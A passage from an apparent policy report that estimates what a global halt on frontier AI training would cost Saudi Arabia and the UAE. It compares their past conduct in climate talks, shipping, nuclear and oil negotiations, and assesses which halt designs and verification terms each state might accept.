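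Outside investors in MGX's fund would bear part of the loss on shares included in the total above, but the size of their stake is not public.

Suppliers usually lose only future sales in a halt, since they have already been paid for delivered chips. But Nvidia must also buy, until 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, under a contract valued at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Neither G42 nor Humain has announced a similar guarantee. Such a guarantee would be valuable to them in a halt, though Nvidia would have to pay out while its own sales were falling.

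Any remaining losses would fall on Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, as shareholders and sometimes as lenders. Yu argues that projects that succeed only in the best case push losses onto the party least able to leave, usually the host country. Saudi Arabia would bear most of Humain's losses because it both owns the company and lends to it. Abu Dhabi has more private partners to share its losses.

### Compared with national wealth and oil

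The highest total loss, $42 billion, is about 3% of the combined assets of PIF and Mubadala, even before deducting the portion others would bear. About $39 billion of it would come from Abu Dhabi's data centres and shares. That is nearly 7% of the UAE's 2024 GDP, though the rent losses would be spread over five years. The Saudi part would be about $3 billion, or 0.2% of Saudi GDP.

A fall in oil prices could cost Saudi Arabia far more than a halt would. The state is earning about $160 billion a year from oil, at an average price of $87 a barrel. If revenue moved in proportion to the price, a fall of $10 a barrel would cost the treasury about $18 billion in one year, more than five times the highest estimate of the kingdom's total loss from a halt. In practice, revenue follows the price less closely. During the war, prices rose but state revenue did not.

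For the UAE, a halt would be like a moderate oil shock. Oil and gas produce about a quarter of its GDP, or $140 billion a year. A 10% fall in their price would cost $14 billion a year, so a $39 billion loss would equal almost three years of such a fall. The comparison overstates the strain on the budget, though, since much of the loss would be a fall in the value of shares.

These comparisons would change if the states carried out their plans. With the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and Humain's 3 GW running, a broad five-year halt would cost $169 billion in rent and strand about $105 billion of data-centre investment. The stranded investment would equal about 8% of the two funds' current assets, compared with roughly 1% at most if a halt came now.

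### Could a halt save the Gulf money?

A halt would save money if it stopped the Gulf from building data centres that would have lost money anyway. By the earlier break-even calculation, investors who see more than a 35% chance of rents halving without a halt should expect a new 1 GW site to lose money. A halt that began before they ordered the chips would spare them that expected loss.

There are reasons to worry about such a crash. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments in which one failure can expose backers and insurers to losses. OpenAI's missed revenue targets are a more direct concern for Abu Dhabi, whose main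 tenant is OpenAI.

A crash is possible, but no surplus of chips had appeared in the first half of 2026, when demand was still growing ahead of supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

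A halt could also set off the crash. Developers would owe rent for chips they could not use for training, lenders would demand more security, and investors would sell. The Gulf would keep the money it had not yet spent, but its existing chips and shares would lose value as they would in any other crash.

The cost of a halt is therefore the difference between what owners would earn with it and without it, and both amounts are uncertain. If there were a 25% chance of rents halving anyway, owners should already expect to lose an eighth of their planned rent. A broad halt that left rents 46% below plan would then add a loss of about 34% of planned rent. Most of the saving from a halt would come from the unbuilt 7 GW, and it would be largest if the halt came before the chip orders.

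## How Saudi Arabia and the UAE acted when earlier global limits threatened their plans

The UAE would lose far more from a training halt than Saudi Arabia, but a government's response does not depend only on how much it would lose. Both states have faced international limits on carbon emissions, nuclear technology and oil production. Saudi Arabia has obstructed climate agreements for three decades. The UAE gave up a sensitive nuclear technology by treaty, and in 2026 it left OPEC after 59 years as a member.

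### Asking for compensation for unsold oil

Oil exporters have long complained about the side effects of governments' policies against climate change. Climate negotiators call these policies "response measures". If European governments tax petrol, drivers buy less of it and Saudi Arabia earns less. The 1992 UN climate convention recognised the problem by listing countries that depend on fossil-fuel income among those with special concerns.

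In the talks on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, oil exporters asked for compensation. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history written for the UN, describes a proposal from Iran on behalf of Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Venezuela for a system to assess exporters' losses and compensate them. Kuwait and Nigeria submitted almost identical texts. In the summer of 1997, Saudi Arabia indicated that it might accept general wording and settle the details of compensation after the treaty was in force. By the autumn, the G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a compensation fund.

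At the Kyoto climate talks, the United States said it saw "no potential for possible agreement on this entire issue". The chairman cut the last mention of compensation from the draft, but a softer paragraph remained as Article 3.14 of the Kyoto Protocol. It says rich countries "shall strive" to meet their emissions targets in ways that minimise harm to developing countries, and lists funding, insurance and technology transfer as matters to consider.

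Fourteen years later, no money had followed. At a UN workshop in Bonn, Tayeb (2011), in *Presentation by Saudi Arabia*, asked whether anyone had carried out finance, insurance or technology activities under the article, and answered "NO!" Saudi Arabia also complained in a written submission that there was no comprehensive framework for assessing whether rich countries complied. edie's *Arab states demand compensation* reported that rich countries' governments had made it plain they would not pay for lost oil exports.

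Saudi negotiators sought compensation for the difference between their country's actual oil sales and the sales it would have made without climate policy. The exporters had trouble showing that they had lost anything, because nobody could observe what sales would have been without that policy. Saudi oil revenue also rose by 37% in 2008, to $281 billion, according to Deccan Herald's *Saudis seek compensation for non-consumption of oil*. An American environmental lobbyist quoted in the article compared the claim to a tobacco company asking for compensation in a settlement over the health risks of smoking.

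Saudi Arabia did obtain a permanent place for response measures on the agenda of the UN climate talks. Response measures have become the fourth most discussed substantive issue there, ahead of adaptation and science, according to research cited in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023). They also have their own forum and a committee of experts, which supports the forum's discussions and writes reports (UNFCCC, *Annual report of the Katowice Committee of Experts*, 2025) but does not pay compensation.

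Saudi Arabia first asked for compensation for lost oil revenue, then for help diversifying its economy, and most recently for support for carbon capture technologies. Its AI programme is a diversification plan of the kind it once asked other countries to finance. If a halt damaged that programme, Saudi diplomats could reuse an argument they have made for years. Their record suggests they could get sympathetic wording and a committee, but would find it much harder to get money, especially as compensation for income not yet earned.

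### How consensus became a veto

Saudi Arabia also gained from the rules of the climate talks. In the early 1990s, it and its allies in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) refused to accept majority voting. Governments never agreed on a voting rule, so they take almost all substantive decisions by consensus. Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts explain that two or three determined countries can therefore block a decision.

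Every country has this veto in theory, but De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025) find in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that power is unequal in practice, partly because poor countries send small delegations that cannot attend parallel meetings or keep negotiating through the night. Saudi delegations have a lot of expertise and draw mostly on the energy ministry, which works closely with Aramco.

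Depledge and colleagues report that one researcher counted 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018. The count leaves out closed meetings, and some of the 45 acts probably had little effect. The Saudi delegation often held up an item it cared little about until other countries made concessions on one that mattered to it. Poor countries were among those harmed, because Saudi negotiators tied aid for countries hit by floods and drought to their own claims, and donors did not want to send money to oil exporters.

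Saudi Arabia was still using the tactic at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. A Saudi delegate threatened to bring down the whole agreement if the text targeted the kingdom's oil industry, according to ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia actively undermines Cop30 deal* (2025). ADHRB campaigns against human-rights abuses in the Gulf and is not neutral, but its account fits the earlier pattern.

Other governments have made it easier for Saudi Arabia to slow the talks. Depledge and colleagues observe that some countries hide behind Saudi objections, and that the Saudi delegation stays quiet when a dispute between the United States and China is already causing delay.

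Saudi Arabia would have the same veto over an AI agreement only if governments negotiated it in a forum that required consensus. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could settle the terms before either Gulf state joined. A UN conference open to every country would suit Saudi diplomats far better.

### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by majority vote, so Saudi Arabia needed a different tactic there. The dispute was over the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a limit.

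| Date | Decision | Result | Gulf role |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approve the framework | 63 for, 16 against | Saudi Arabia called the vote, and both states voted against |
| October 2025 | Postpone adoption for a year | 57 for, 49 against, 21 abstentions | Saudi Arabia proposed the delay |
| December 2026 | Adopt the framework | No vote, and a weaker outline as the basis for new talks | A group including Saudi Arabia supplied one of the new ideas |

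The April figures come from AFP's *UN shipping body approves global carbon pricing system* (2025). Before the October meeting, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and several other countries submitted an economic analysis warning of inflation, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The United States and Saudi Arabia also proposed a change to the adoption procedure that would have made it harder for the rules to take effect.

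On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* reports that Saudi Arabia instead moved to adjourn for a year, and that the IMO's lawyers confirmed that a procedural motion comes first. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* quotes the Saudi delegation urging members to "take a pause and choose unity". The motion to adjourn passed with three more votes than it needed.

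Saudi Arabia chose the right motion, but it was not mainly responsible for the rise from 16 votes to 57 in six months. American pressure probably did much to make the motion pass. Between the two votes, the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs and sanctions, according to an update to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*. The votes were also on different questions, so a government could favour the rules and still want more time. China voted for the framework in April and for the delay in October, according to AFP and Lloyd's List.

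IMO (2025) announced that the adjourned session would resume in 12 months, but the committee did not reconvene it at a meeting that ended on 4 December 2026. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), members agreed on an outline for a new text, under which the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Naharnet's *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (2026) reports that members could adopt the text in October 2027 if negotiators approve it that April.

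The outline contains a proposal, from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let shipping companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a fund for poorer countries. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who complains that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work". Most governments, including China and the EU, still support the original framework, but a minority has delayed it by two years and reopened its main terms.

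The same approach could work against a training halt if the United States opposed the halt. One delay would also be more likely to lead to another than it is in shipping, because G42 and Humain could install more chips during each year of talks and would then have more to lose from a halt.

### The UAE as climate host

The UAE joined Saudi Arabia in asking for compensation in 1997 and opposing the shipping charge in 2025, but it acted differently when it hosted the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai. Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the state oil company ADNOC, presided over the talks. On the first day, governments agreed to start a fund for countries damaged by climate change, and the UAE pledged $100 million to it.

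During the conference, OPEC's secretary-general wrote to the group's members, which then included the UAE, urging them to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia resisted such language. Al Jaber still steered the conference to a final decision that called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", something no earlier climate conference had called for.

As host, the UAE had its own reasons to want an agreement. A failed conference would have embarrassed it in front of nearly 200 governments, many of which had doubted that an oil executive could run the talks fairly. The final decision also had little effect on ADNOC, because it set no production limit for any country. The company kept its plan to raise capacity to 5 million barrels a day by 2027.

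The Dubai conference and the shipping vote together suggest that the UAE is willing to back broad international goals and wants credit for brokering them, but will oppose a rule that puts a specific charge on its trade. It would therefore probably be more willing to support a declaration that frontier AI needs limits than a threshold of 10²⁴ operations with inspectors in Abu Dhabi.

### What the UAE gave up for nuclear power

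Nuclear power is the closest precedent for AI chips because the UAE could not produce the technology itself and the United States controlled much of it. In 2009 the two governments signed a "123 agreement", named after the section of American law that governs civil nuclear trade. The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. Enriched uranium and the plutonium separated by reprocessing can both be used in reactor fuel or bombs.

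In return the UAE got access to American nuclear technology and American approval for its programme. That approval mattered because the four reactors it bought from South Korea used American technology in their design. The last of the four began commercial operation in 2024. Together they have a capacity of 5.6 GW, slightly more than the whole planned AI campus would draw, and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

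The UAE gave up little by making this concession, because it had no enrichment plant to close and could buy fuel abroad for less than it would cost to make its own. It also gained the right to ask for talks on changing its agreement if the United States gives another country in the Middle East better terms.

The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement suggests that it might accept a training halt. It would again be giving up an activity it hardly practises, in this case frontier training, and could keep the business it wants, inference. It would also have to admit inspectors, as it already does at its reactors. But the 2009 agreement gave the UAE a new industry, whereas a halt would take business away from one it is already building. To offer a similar bargain, other governments would have to provide something alongside the halt, such as a secure supply of chips.

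### Saudi Arabia holds out for better terms

Saudi Arabia wanted reactors too, but for more than a decade it refused to give up uranium enrichment. It had a security motive as well as a commercial one. Al-Monitor's *Why US-Saudi nuclear deal could encounter hurdles in Congress* (2026) lists Riyadh's stated interest in acquiring nuclear weapons if Iran does among the likely objections in Congress to a nuclear deal.

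The United States shifted its position first. On 22 July 2026, the U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed a civil nuclear agreement (Robles, 2026, *U.S., Saudi Arabia sign civil nuclear deal*). *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that the agreement could open the way to uranium enrichment in the kingdom. Donald Trump sent it to Congress in August for a 90-day review, which Parks (2026), in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*, expected to begin after the summer recess. Such agreements normally take effect after the review unless Congress votes to block them.

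The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was not yet in force in early December. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects it to take effect later that month but warns that the next Congress could make it hard to carry out.

Saudi Arabia appears to have won better terms by waiting than the UAE got in 2009. But waiting delayed its nuclear power program, and it still has no working reactors, while the UAE has four. The UAE may also benefit from Saudi Arabia holding out, because it can now ask Washington for talks to get the same terms.

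The United States set both governments the same condition for the same technology. The UAE accepted it quickly, while Saudi Arabia held out. A negotiator who reached an AI agreement with Abu Dhabi should therefore not assume that Riyadh would sign the same text, and any extra concession to Riyadh could reopen the deal with Abu Dhabi.

### Oil quotas, until the UAE left

Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted limits on oil, their main product, for decades because the limits made them richer. OPEC members, and since 2016 a wider group, OPEC+, that includes Russia, agree on how much oil each may produce. If all of them cut output by 5% and the price rises by 10%, each earns 4.5% more. But a member that doesn't cut while the others do earns 10% more, so every member would like the others to do the cutting.

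Saudi Arabia has usually made the largest oil production cuts in OPEC+, and in 2023 it cut an extra million barrels a day on its own. It has also punished members that would not make their share of the cuts. When Russia refused a cut in March 2020, Saudi Arabia flooded the market with oil and prices collapsed. Within weeks, OPEC+ agreed on a record cut of 9.7 million barrels a day.

The UAE objected to its share of OPEC+'s oil production limits. The group calculated each country's cut from a baseline meant to reflect how much that country could produce. The UAE had spent heavily on new capacity, and an old baseline left much of that capacity idle. In July 2021 it blocked a deal until the group agreed to raise its baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million, short of the 3.8 million it had asked for.

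That settlement ended when the UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, during the war with Iran. *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) traces the decision to years of growing tension. In September the country produced 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed in May, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The International Energy Agency puts September production at 4.4 million barrels a day.

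At $87 a barrel, the average for the year to August, the additional 470,000 barrels a day would be worth about $15 billion a year. The UAE would earn less than it would have under the quota only if its exit lowered the price by more than 12%. That was unlikely in 2026 because the war was holding back other producers. It is not yet known how much the exit would cost the UAE in an oversupplied market.

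Saudi Arabia remains in OPEC as its largest producer. Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) reports that three months after the UAE left, the wider OPEC+ alliance could still make joint decisions, though its members kept arguing over quotas.

Quotas were acceptable because they raised the price, the members set them, and any member could leave. A ban on training would have none of these features unless negotiators added them. A cap on new chips would come closer because it would raise rents, but the Gulf owns too little of the world's compute to have much say over its level.

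The dispute over baselines is the one most likely to recur. If an agreement gave each country a share of the world's compute, negotiators would have to decide whether to base shares on installed chips or planned data centres. The UAE would get a few hundred megawatts at most if they counted installed chips, but it could claim 5 GW if they counted planned data centres. A government that expected such a negotiation would have good reason to build quickly beforehand.

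### Does dependence on foreign chips change the picture?

Saudi Arabia could obstruct climate talks for 30 years with few consequences because it owns its oil and no other government could shut down its wells. Saudi delegates also cared little about their reputation. The kingdom is in a weaker position on AI because it depends on Washington for chips.

The nuclear record suggests that this dependence matters but does not guarantee agreement. Both states needed foreign reactors, yet only the UAE gave up enrichment to get them. Saudi Arabia could wait because uranium does not go out of date and the kingdom had plenty of oil and gas to burn in the meantime. Waiting is harder in AI because chips wear out, and ten years without new ones would be about twice the working life of a country's existing stock. Both governments accepted American security conditions to get chips in 2025, which suggests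 they feel this pressure.

But dependence on Washington could lead the Gulf states either to accept a halt or to resist one. If the United States led a halt, the 2009 agreement would be the best guide to how the UAE might respond. If it opposed one, the shipping vote would be the better guide, and American threats might again back Saudi diplomats.

### Is expected income easier to give up?

Oil revenue already funds Gulf budgets, while income from AI is still mostly a forecast, and governments usually fight harder to keep existing income than to protect income they hope for. A halt would also put few Saudi or Emirati workers out of a job, and neither country has an AI ministry as influential as the Saudi energy ministry is in climate talks. However, AI companies that answer to the rulers do not need to lobby for their interests.

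The earlier cases only partly support the idea that expected income is easy to give up. Saudi Arabia's compensation claims were always about future sales, and it pressed them even in years of record revenue. It also spent a decade defending its right to enrich uranium, although it had no enrichment industry.

The UAE's conduct depended more on what it had already paid for. It gave up uranium enrichment before building a plant, but it left OPEC after investing in oil capacity that its quota kept idle. The rest of the Abu Dhabi campus is also unbuilt, so a limit on training would be much easier for the UAE to accept now than after G42 had bought chips for several gigawatts and a treaty required it to leave some of them unused.

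## What the two governments say about AI limits and what they would bargain for

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have taken a public position on a training halt. Both have signed general declarations about AI risk, and in 2026 the UAE signed several that Saudi Arabia did not. None of these includes a commitment to stop training. What the two governments would accept, or want in return, therefore has to be inferred from their interests and past conduct.

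### What each government has signed

Both states signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at the first of a series of international AI summits. The declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China, according to Arab News' *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement* (2023). The signatories agreed to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI but set no limit on training.

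Both also signed the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Two Abu Dhabi organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (a state research centre that builds language models), went further and joined 14 other developers there in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. No Saudi company made this promise. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so the promise is much weaker than a halt.

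In February 2025, the UAE signed the closing statement of the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The table lists the other main documents.

| Date | Document | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | Signed |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity | Signed | Not among the Gulf signatories named |
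| September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Signed | Not on the first list |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Not on the first list | Not on the first list |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Not among the ten signatories |

The September document, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), matters most for a halt. It carries the names of 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission, including the Emirati foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed. The leaders want companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders did not propose a halt,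 though such an institution could one day run one.

Neither the United States nor China was on that list. The day after it was published, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The UAE had therefore endorsed an idea that the United States, its main chip supplier, opposed.

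Saudi Arabia took a different position that week. Its foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, spoke about sustainable development and benefiting from AI, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24. The kingdom could still sign the call, which remains open to other leaders.

The Paris Call of November 2026 goes further, committing its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to independent evaluation of models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six countries to sign, of which Bahrain is the only Gulf state. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed.

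The UAE did join a separate French declaration on protecting children a day later, as The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports, so it evidently had no objection to signing French texts on AI. It may have found the Paris Call too demanding, or it may not have signed it yet.

The UAE is also active in Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. It joined in January 2026, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The group had 35 members by June. That month, Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE signed its joint statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The signatories recommitted to "pro-innovation policy", and officials from G42, Core42 and MGX travelled with the Emirati delegation, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington.

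In November the UAE and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Saudi Arabia deals with Washington on AI mainly through bilateral agreements, including a strategic AI partnership that the two governments signed in November 2025.

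Within five months, the UAE promised to support innovation, called for control of frontier models and agreed to guard American technology. These positions are compatible only because none includes a limit on training. A treaty with a training threshold would force the UAE to choose between them.

### What Emirati officials have said

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, has spoken about AI rules more often than any other Gulf official. He has warned about both too little regulation and too much.

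In October 2023 the UAE's AI minister said that a big catastrophe loomed if governments took too long to regulate AI (The National, 2023). A month later he compared overregulation to the resistance of calligraphers who kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years (Hetzner, 2023, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). In 2024 he told a Dubai meeting that governments must set boundaries or risk losing control of the technology (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). By April 2025 he was describing the country's AI ethos as acceleration (Economy Middle East, *Dubai AI Week*).

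Al Olama's distinction between AI and its uses helps reconcile these remarks. "You cannot govern AI," he said in 2023 remarks published in Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. He wanted governments to regulate particular uses instead, and to reach a consensus sooner than they had on climate change. On that view, a government could ban AI from making certain medical decisions but should not stop a company from training a model. A training halt is what he argued against, because it restricts the technology before anyone has used it.

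The Emirati government's position may have shifted since then. The September 2026 call includes capability thresholds, which apply to models rather than their uses. But it was the foreign minister who signed it, and Al Olama has not publicly withdrawn his earlier argument.

At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Al Olama said that AI must be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to avoid becoming tyrannical. He also called for computing infrastructure worldwide and an independent judiciary to help institutions like the UN shape AI's future, according to The National (2026). Both ideas would suit the UAE in a negotiation, because it builds infrastructure outside the leading AI countries and a court would give a small state a way to challenge decisions by large ones.

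Eric Xing, president of Abu Dhabi's state-founded AI university, came closest to rejecting a halt, though he was not speaking for either government. He told Arab News in 2023 that the harm from AI was "manageable" and did not yet justify severe restrictions or "shutting down" research. He was describing the models of three years ago.

### Swing states or American partners

Some foreign-policy researchers would expect the Gulf states to have considerable influence over a halt. In 2023, Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs wrote about "geopolitical swing states", which can deal with both Washington and Beijing and gain from their rivalry. He included Gulf states because of the capital they can invest abroad. A 2025 report by Richard Fontaine and Gibbs McKinley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Saudi Arabia among six "global swing states" but leaves out the UAE.

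Brijesh Singh, a consultant at the technology company Wipro, told Arab News in 2023 that Gulf countries, as "neutral parties", could help turn discussions about AI into practical methods. Neither state has a leading AI developer to protect, and both trade with the United States and China. In principle, they could host sites where American and Chinese inspectors check each other's computing.

The terms on which the two states get their chips weaken this argument. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring, and the UAE has now joined Pax Silica, whose members are trying to keep sensitive technology away from China. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links the San Francisco Declaration to competition with China. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that a Pax Silica member could run a neutral inspection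 site.

The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, described Emirati and Qatari membership as a move from a security system based on oil to "silicon statecraft". Helberg was promoting his own project, but his description fits the UAE's choices. Saudi Arabia looks more neutral because it has signed fewer of these documents, but it needs an American licence for its advanced chips, so it has even less freedom to use its neutrality.

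Both states can still shift between the United States and China on oil, trade and diplomacy. The two powers disagreed about AI regulation at the Security Council in September, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), and Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could host talks between them without needing any chips. But a host gets little say over the terms if other countries could host the talks instead.

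### Which halt would each state accept?

The table gives a likely response to each of three designs. All the entries are inferences, and a change in American policy could reverse any of them.

| Design | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs only | Accept, if inference and chip supplies continue | Accept late and for a price |
| Cap on all large data centres | Resist | Resist |
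| Freeze on chip sales | Resist before its orders arrive, tolerate a short freeze afterwards | Resist most strongly |

A ban that covered only training would cost the UAE mostly by reducing the value of MGX's stakes in Anthropic and other developers. Rent from Stargate UAE would fall much less if the site mainly ran models for users. Saudi Arabia has a smaller known stake, in SpaceX, and far fewer AI chips. Its main worry would be the 500 MW data centre it plans with xAI, which trains frontier models.

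Saudi Arabia therefore has less to lose from this kind of ban, so it can hold out for concessions, as it did over uranium enrichment. The UAE would want to settle the rules before G42 ordered chips for the rest of its campus.

A cap on all large data centres would threaten inference as well as training, and would leave most of the data centres both states have planned unbuilt. The two governments would probably oppose it together but disagree about how to measure existing capacity. They had similar data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, so counting all data centres would treat them roughly as equals. Counting AI chips would favour the UAE once the first phase of Stargate UAE opened.

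The two states would differ most over a freeze on chip sales. If G42 had its first 100,000 chips and a freeze raised rental prices from $3 to $4 per chip-hour, those chips would bring in about $0.6 billion more a year. The UAE might quietly welcome such a freeze for a year or two, but not one that outlasted the chips, because it could not replace them.

Humain would gain far less from higher rents because it has few chips to rent out, and it would have to abandon most of its 3 GW target. The lost profit might be small, since new data centres at the old rent would return only about 4% a year. But Saudi Arabia would be shut out of an industry that the crown prince has made a national priority and in which its smaller neighbour already had a place.

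### What they would ask for

Both governments would almost certainly demand an exemption for inference. Other countries would give up little by granting it, because they want to keep using AI too, and most proposals for a training halt already allow inference. Ensuring that exempt chips are not used for training is harder. If the owner of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE secretly diverted 1% of its computing power to training, the training run would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 12 days. The diverted chips would draw only 2 MW, too little to stand out in the site's electricity use. The exemption would therefore weaken a halt unless inspectors could continuously monitor what the chips were running.

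Delivery of chips already ordered would matter more to Saudi Arabia, which has received fewer. Suppliers would be glad to deliver, and the buyers would avoid paying for chips they never received. Other countries, however, would face a larger risk of cheating. If G42 received chips for the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE and then broke the agreement, those chips could reach the same limit in less than an hour.

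Negotiators could limit this risk by requiring that the chips go only to inspected buildings. They would also need a cut-off date for orders that falls before the talks begin. Otherwise, buyers would rush to place orders, and a concession meant to protect past investments would cover new ones. Humain's orders would be of little use without American licences, so its negotiators would also have to ask Washington to promise those.

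Either state might ask for compensation, although neither received any money when they sought it for unsold oil. Much of their estimated loss would be a fall in share prices, and investors elsewhere would have the same claim. Few governments would tell their voters that they were compensating Abu Dhabi for a fall in the value of its Anthropic shares.

A guaranteed minimum rent for chips installed before the halt would be cheaper and easier to defend. If a broad halt cut the market rent to $1.80 per chip-hour, a guarantee at the earlier break-even rent of $2.48 would cost about $0.4 billion a year for Stargate UAE's first phase and $2.1 billion for a full gigawatt, assuming customers still rented the chips 70% of the time. The sponsors could strengthen the halt by stopping payments to any owner who refused inspection. If they extended the guarantee to new chips, they would be paying the Gulf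 to build unneeded data centres.

The UAE would probably press harder than Saudi Arabia for a place among the decision-makers, since it has already called for an institution that would bring states together. Scher and colleagues propose giving most of the power to the United States and China. A seat for the UAE would dilute those two countries' control, and India, France and Japan would expect seats too.

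The effect of Gulf membership on a halt would depend on the voting rule. If loosening the limits required broad agreement, one more member would make that harder. But if renewing or tightening them required consensus, a state that earned money from computing could block either. The founders could offer the Gulf states a voice in how inspections work and a right to appeal, but no vote on the threshold. Al Olama's proposal for an independent judiciary suggests that the UAE might value the right to appeal.

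The UAE has the most to offer on its demand to host inspected computing. According to Middle East AI News, the UAE has proposed a system that would let Pax Silica members verify where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 is already building a monitoring system for the US government. If a treaty forced owners of small clusters around the world to move their chips into monitored buildings, Khazna could rent them the space.

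Other countries would take on several risks by agreeing:

- A system that checks for Chinese users cannot necessarily tell training from inference. The treaty's inspectors would have to test it for that purpose.
- Chinese inspectors might see valuable American models or customer data at Stargate UAE. Washington would be reluctant to allow this, while Beijing would be reluctant to trust a site that only Americans could inspect.
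- The site would stand within range of Iranian missiles, and the UAE may put its most sensitive buildings inside mountains.
- The host could seize a large stock of chips if the agreement collapsed.

Foreign control of a remote shutdown system would reduce the last risk, but it would also let outsiders switch off computing that Emirati ministries and companies use every day. The UAE's willingness to accept foreign control would be a good test of whether it wanted to support a halt or mainly to earn rent from one.

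### Would exposure make the Gulf an opponent?

Financial exposure to a halt does not by itself predict what the two governments do. Governments that would lose money from a halt have a reason to oppose it, and the UAE's exposure grows as G42 installs more chips. But the UAE, which has far more to lose than Saudi Arabia, signed the September 2026 call, while Saudi Arabia was not on the first list of signatories. The UAE gave up nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of how it would treat a binding threshold.

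The heads of some companies in which the two governments have invested have also asked for limits. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed a slowdown in September. Abu Dhabi owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Humain owns shares in Musk's company. Gulf officials who opposed any slowdown would be contradicting people whose judgement they had backed with money. They could still argue that a slowdown agreed among companies is better than a treaty.

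A halt now would cost at most about 3% of the combined assets of PIF and Mubadala. That would justify hard bargaining over the halt's design, but hardly a break with Washington. Exposure leads the UAE to oppose particular designs, especially those that restrict inference or leave paid-for chips undelivered. This could change once several gigawatts of computing capacity are running.

### Does the Gulf's view matter if Washington decides?

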